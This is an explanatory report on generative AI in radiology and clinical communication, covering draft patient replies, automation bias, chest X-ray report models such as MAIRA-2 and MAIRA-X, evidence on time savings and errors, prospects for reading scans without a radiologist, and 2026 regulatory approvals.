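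Shan Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4's ability to draft replies to patients' messages, according to Mass General Brigham. They used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question for the doctor. Six radiation oncologists wrote their own replies, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's without being told their source. They judged 58.3 percent of the drafts fit to send unedited. If sent unedited, 7.1 percent could have put the patient at risk, and 0.6 percent at risk of death, most often because the draft did not urgently tell the patient to seek care.

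The worst drafts therefore failed on the emergencies, such as chest pain, that Lungren said doctors look for in these messages. The edited replies were also closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies doctors wrote themselves. The doctors may have liked the extra explanation, or they may have relied on the draft to determine what to cover. The patients were invented and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 7.1 percent shouldn't be used as an estimate for current software. Danielle Bitterman, the study's senior researcher, called a human in the loop essential but not "a single solution," and warned that doctors could miss more errors as they come to rely on the models.

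Simple arithmetic shows why her warning matters. The share of documents that still contain an error after review equals the share of drafts with an error multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers miss. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the two factors combine.

| Assumed situation | Bad drafts per 1,000 | Share missed | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model, alert reviewers | 50 | 20% | 10 |
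| Better model, equally alert reviewers | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Better model, reviewers who trust it more | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Better model, errors that are harder to spot | 20 | 60% | 12 |

In the third row, the model makes 60 percent fewer errors, but patients gain nothing. The last row shows the case that worries Granstedt and colleagues, in which more errors remain with the better model than with the worse one. The calculation leaves out any mistakes that reviewers introduce by changing correct text.

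Real figures from pathology are more encouraging. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3 percent). The researchers judged that in 12 of those 120 (10 percent), accuracy fell because the pathologist adopted the AI's wrong answer. That count excludes cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so pathologists may have missed a larger share of the AI's errors. The result still looks far better than the mammography one, which suggests that no single miss rate will hold for every tool, so a hospital would have to measure the rate for the tools it uses.

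### Why summaries may be riskier than impressions

Mongan judges whether a tool is ready by how easily the user can spot its mistakes. In July 2025 he told RSNA that generated impressions were ready, as were systems that turn a radiologist's free-flowing dictation into a structured report. In both cases the radiologist has just described the findings and can see fairly easily what the software has added or dropped. He thought summaries of notes and reports might need another year or two, because checking them is neither easy nor efficient.

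Lungren gives summaries a much higher priority, and in 2023 he named summarizing among the text uses that excited him most. But a doctor can fully check a summary of ten years of reports only by reading all of them, and otherwise has to trust that nothing is missing. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research showing that automation bias grows as checking becomes more complicated, which supports Mongan on this point.

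The tumor board timeline falls between impressions and summaries. Its links let a reader quickly detect an invented entry, so it is safer than an unsourced summary, but a missing biopsy would be just as hard to notice. Mongan's timeframe of a year or two runs from mid-2026 to mid-2027. Better models may have shortened it, but the remaining omissions would be no easier to see even if there were fewer of them.

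### Retraining and monitoring after approval

A reviewer sees one document at a time and may not notice a model slowly getting worse. Lungren raised this problem in 2023, when he asked how a model could keep up if a new pandemic hit. He thought the FDA had been reasonable to start by treating AI like other software and forbidding it to keep learning after approval. But he also wanted models to improve, and he credited the agency for a 2019 proposal on continuous learning and a refined version that had just come out.

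As Lungren explained the idea to This Week Health, a hospital with the right expertise could submit a plan to the FDA for retraining a model on its own data, then follow it without returning to the agency every time. This seemed "pretty responsible" to him because the field had learned so much about bias and drift in five years. He fully expected more problems and did not know whether the FDA would get the rules right the first time.

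The FDA calls the plans Lungren mentioned predetermined change control plans, and it issued final guidance on them in December 2024. Under that guidance, a manufacturer applying to market a device describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. Because hospitals don't submit these applications, Lungren's idea of hospitals managing their own retraining goes beyond what the guidance provides for.

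The plans also apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. According to RSNA, many language model tools may never go through an FDA evaluation, leaving hospitals to question the vendors and monitor the results themselves. In a later episode of his podcast, Stanford Online's *Tracking and Trusting AI in Medicine*, Lungren and Shantanu Nundy, a physician who advises the FDA on AI, discussed how hard it is to monitor these tools in real use. They also discussed alert fatigue, which sets in when clinicians get so many warnings that they stop reading them.

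## Draft reports from images and reading without a radiologist

In July 2023 Lungren told This Week Health that general models might come to replace narrow ones in radiology too, now that computer scientists were training them on pictures and words together. Such a model is trained on many photographs of dogs beside paragraphs containing the word "dog" and learns to connect the two. He expected medical images to take longer than text because of the ratio of signal to noise, the variability and the potential for bias. An early cancer may be a faint smudge behind a rib, for example, and two hospitals' X-rays of the same chest can look different.

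That May he and Rajpurkar had reviewed imaging AI in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that practice lagged well behind expectations, according to Health Imaging. Models often performed worse outside the institutions that developed them, few researchers had studied AI prospectively in real clinics, and few products interpreted a whole image. They expected future language models to accept images and speech and to respond with explanations and annotated images. A single model that could handle every part of interpretation, including the report, still seemed far off.

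By April 2025, Lungren saw "a clear line of sight to go from images to draft reports," he told Microsoft Research. But in the same interview he described a "multimodal medical AI gap" between how well models reason over text and how well they handle medical images, video and other data. His comparison of medical imaging AI to GPT-2 loosely describes this gap.

An older test shows the kind of gap he meant. RSNA's *Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Vision, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, correctly answered 81.5 percent of text-only questions from old radiology training exams but only 47.8 percent of questions with an image. On one question, it missed an obvious lesion of the left adrenal gland and described a liver lesion that did not exist, but still picked the right answer.

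Lungren's two statements are compatible because a draft doesn't have to be right every time if a radiologist corrects it. By 2025 there were also specialized models that described chest X-rays much better than general chatbots did. Lungren had co-authored papers on three of these specialized models.

### How a model turns an X-ray into text

Hyland, Bannur and colleagues (2023), in *MAIRA-1*, describe the simplest of the three. Lungren was one of the 15 authors, most of them at Microsoft Research. The model works in four steps:

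1. An image encoder divides the X-ray, resized to 518 by 518 pixels, into 1,369 small squares. It turns each square into a list of numbers that represents what is there. The encoder had already learned from 838,000 chest X-rays.
2. A small network called an adapter converts each list into the form in which a language model receives words.
3. The language model receives the converted squares, an instruction to describe the findings and, if available, the reason for the examination.
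4. It writes the findings a piece of a word at a time. Each choice depends on the image, the instruction and the text so far.

The researchers trained the model on about 130,000 examinations from a Boston hospital, adjusting the adapter and the language model to make the radiologists' wording more likely. The model therefore picks up radiologists' habits along with their observations. For example, radiologists often write that something has changed since the last scan, and Hyland and colleagues warned that MAIRA-1, which receives only one image, would invent such comparisons.

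Its successor, MAIRA-2, also receives the previous X-ray and report, and a side view of the chest. In the *MAIRA-2* paper, which Lungren also co-wrote, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) trained a version without the earlier studies to see what difference they made. That version still wrote about changes over time nearly as often as the hospital's radiologists did, although it had no earlier X-ray or report to compare with. MAIRA-2 can also draw a box on the image around each finding to show the radiologist where to check. Like links in a text summary, the boxes don't show what the model left out.

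A chest radiologist reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's drafts and accepted 123 of 135 sentences unchanged. Of the 25 corrections, 15 were for omissions, two of them clinically significant. The radiologist compared the work to that of a junior or mid-level resident and wanted an expert to review every report before anyone signed it.

The third model, LLaVA-Rad, is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so patients' images need not leave the hospital. In *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to compare the model's drafts with radiologists' reports. On the main test, only 6.79 percent of the drafts were free of clinically significant errors. This standard is harsh because the model is marked down wherever it differs from one radiologist's report, but a radiologist would still have had a lot to fix.

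Later results are much better. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a new model trained on 3.1 million examinations from the Mayo Clinic. Lungren was not an author. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 examinations without knowing whether a person or the model had written them.

| Share of reports with | Radiologists' originals | MAIRA-X |
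|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

Sharma and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in the rates of critical error, though they call the rates "comparable." The difference amounts to 16 more reports with a critical error in every 1,000. They also found that MAIRA-2 did not carry over well to Mayo's patients, the weakness Lungren and Rajpurkar had pointed out in 2023.

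### How much time the drafts save

The best evidence from live practice comes from Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, whose engineers built their own model. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 reported before they had the tool. Average documentation time fell 15.5 percent, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists without the tool got no faster over the same period. The radiologists' colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as the model's drafts, and found no difference in accuracy.

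In this non-randomized study, radiologists could choose whether to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for easier scans. Huang and colleagues ask for experimental evidence.

The publicity made stronger claims than the paper. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* led with a 40 percent gain, which only some radiologists achieved, and described the drafts as 95 percent complete. In the paper, the radiologists' edits to a typical report equaled 31 percent of the draft's word count for chest images and 63 percent for other parts of the body, though some of those edits were probably stylistic. The university was also starting to commercialize the tool.

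A laboratory study found a larger time saving. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues asked five radiologists to report on 758 chest X-rays, first without AI and later with drafts from a South Korean company's model. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* says that average reading time fell 42 percent, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The radiologists also detected 87.4 percent of abnormalities of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, up from 77.7 percent. Because the session with AI came second, practice may explain some of the improvement. One radiologist, who distrusted the drafts throughout, was slower with them.

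That reader may have checked more carefully. The fast readers may have had good drafts, or automation bias may have led them to check less. Their higher sensitivity suggests that reading faster did not make them less accurate in this study.

Newer models should need less editing. HLTH (2026), a health technology events company, describes one trained on eight million pairs of X-rays and reports. Radiologists accepted 70.5 percent of its reports without changes, compared with 73.3 percent of reports written by other radiologists.

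### Hinton's prediction and the year 2028

Lungren's 2023 interview on Artificial Intelligence and You started from Hinton's 2016 remark that medicine should stop training radiologists. Lee raised the remark with him again in 2025, moved the deadline to 2028, and asked whether Hinton was right.

Lungren said he would not dodge the question, but his answer addressed a different one. He expected "autonomous reads across some segments of what we do," and called some form of this by 2028 "a reasonable expectation." This forecast is much weaker than Hinton's, because it would come true if software reported one kind of examination on its own and radiologists kept reading the rest. Lungren added that much would depend on the health system and its incentives, but did not say which incentives.

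Some countries have about five imaging specialists for the whole population, and Lungren said the technology "can't come fast enough" for them. In the United States, he said, the problem is burnout and too many scans for the radiologists available. Figures from Northwestern University support this, with scan volumes growing by up to 5 percent a year and training positions by 2 percent.

The software should be judged against what patients would get without it. In a country with five specialists, often nobody trained in imaging would otherwise look at the scan. Even a draft report there would usually go straight to the doctor or nurse treating the patient, so the software would in practice be reading autonomously. A model with MAIRA-X's error rate could still do a lot of good there. In the United States, patients would usually get a radiologist's report late, so using the software is justified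 only if it is nearly as accurate as the radiologist or the delay is dangerous.

The case for reading images without a radiologist is strongest in the places where there is the least evidence that it works. If MAIRA-2 lost accuracy at another American hospital, a similar model may not work in a rural clinic with older equipment and different diseases.

### Leaving normal scans to the software

Lungren told Lee that some of the scans a radiologist looks at each day are normal or close to it. He wondered whether AI could handle these, with a safety net. He did not say what the safety net would be. He also gave no numbers, so the following example uses assumed ones.

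Suppose 100 of every 1,000 chest X-rays show something important, and radiologists miss 10 percent of these findings. The software reports 600 of the X-rays as normal on its own, but 10 of those are abnormal. A second program rechecks the 600 and finds five of the 10 mistakes, which a radiologist then corrects.

| Arrangement | Missed in scans no radiologist reads | Missed by radiologists | Total missed per 1,000 |
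|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Radiologists read everything, then software catches half their misses | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Software reports 600 alone | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Software reports 600 alone, with the safety net | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| As above, and radiologists with more time miss only 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

With the safety net, radiologists have about 60 percent fewer scans to read, but four more findings are missed. The total returns to 10 only if radiologists use the extra time to read the remaining scans much more accurately. The second arrangement is the safest, but it saves no reading time.

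The example probably makes autonomous reading look somewhat worse than it is, because the scans that software wrongly labels normal tend to be difficult for people too. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model's drafts could identify patients with an unexpected collapsed lung that needed urgent attention. The model flagged 24 of 33 cases. Radiologists had described eight of the nine cases it missed as small, suspected or uncertain.

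Evidence supports using software as a second reader. Carey's *Large radiology practice likes generative AI report tool* describes a practice that ran a model on 34,680 chest X-ray studies over two weeks and compared its reports with the radiologists'. Thirty-six studies got a second look because the reports disagreed, and nine of them showed a collapsed lung that the radiologist had missed. Finding those nine seems well worth the 27 unnecessary second looks. But the same model detected only 62.4 percent of collapsed lungs overall, so it would have been dangerous on its own. The newer model that HLTH describes detected 95.3 percent, though in a different set of patients.

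### The radiologists' best argument

The best argument against autonomous reading comes from Hong, who led the five-reader study and likes the drafts. She said in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article that followed a debate at the society's 2025 meeting, that models do poorly on some rare and subtle findings and hallucinate instead. A radiologist who looks at the image can correct these errors, but in an autonomous read nobody looks, and the report may seem normal to the doctor who receives it.

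She also thinks it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" is ready, because products differ so much. When she compared four models, the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28 to 67 percent and the share with hallucinations from 5 to 55 percent. And if an autonomous report misses a cancer, the law is unclear about who is responsible. That should trouble Lungren, who said in 2023 that as a patient he wanted to look the responsible person in the eye.

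Hong sets too strict a standard when she says that autonomy requires zero hallucinations. Radiologists aren't error-free either, since 3.0 percent of Mayo reports had critical errors. She expects developers to solve the hallucination problem soon, but better models would not settle who is responsible for a mistake.

Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, took the other side in the debate. He argued that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading one doesn't require a medical degree and AI can do it alone. In a case from Northwestern that counts against his argument, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large collapsed lung because a preliminary reading of the X-ray had missed it, then called the patient back six hours later. The X-ray clearly mattered, although a person misread it. In an informal poll by the society's meeting newspaper,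 68.4 percent sided with Jha's opponent, Warren Gefter, who said the models were not ready.

### What regulators have allowed

In September 2026 the company Vara received a European certificate, covering 32 countries, for software that reports normal breast screening examinations without a radiologist's direct review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). This is very close to Lungren's idea of leaving normal scans to the software, and it came well before 2028. Breast screening is a good place to start because most of the women are healthy and the radiologist is looking for one disease. The certificate allows the software's use but doesn't show how many screening programs have adopted it.

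Lungren's forecast was about the United States, where developers are still seeking permission to sell AI that drafts reports. Aidoc announced in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) that the FDA had granted the designation to First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in the review, but not permission to sell the product. The FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth in September, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). That tool uses a large general-purpose imaging model but only marks suspected abnormalities.

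Harrison.ai received the same designation for its drafting software in November. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49 percent in a pilot study, and says a radiologist will approve every report. The FDA has not cleared the software. By the company's count, only 16 percent of devices with the designation have reached the market, though two of its own four designated devices have been cleared.
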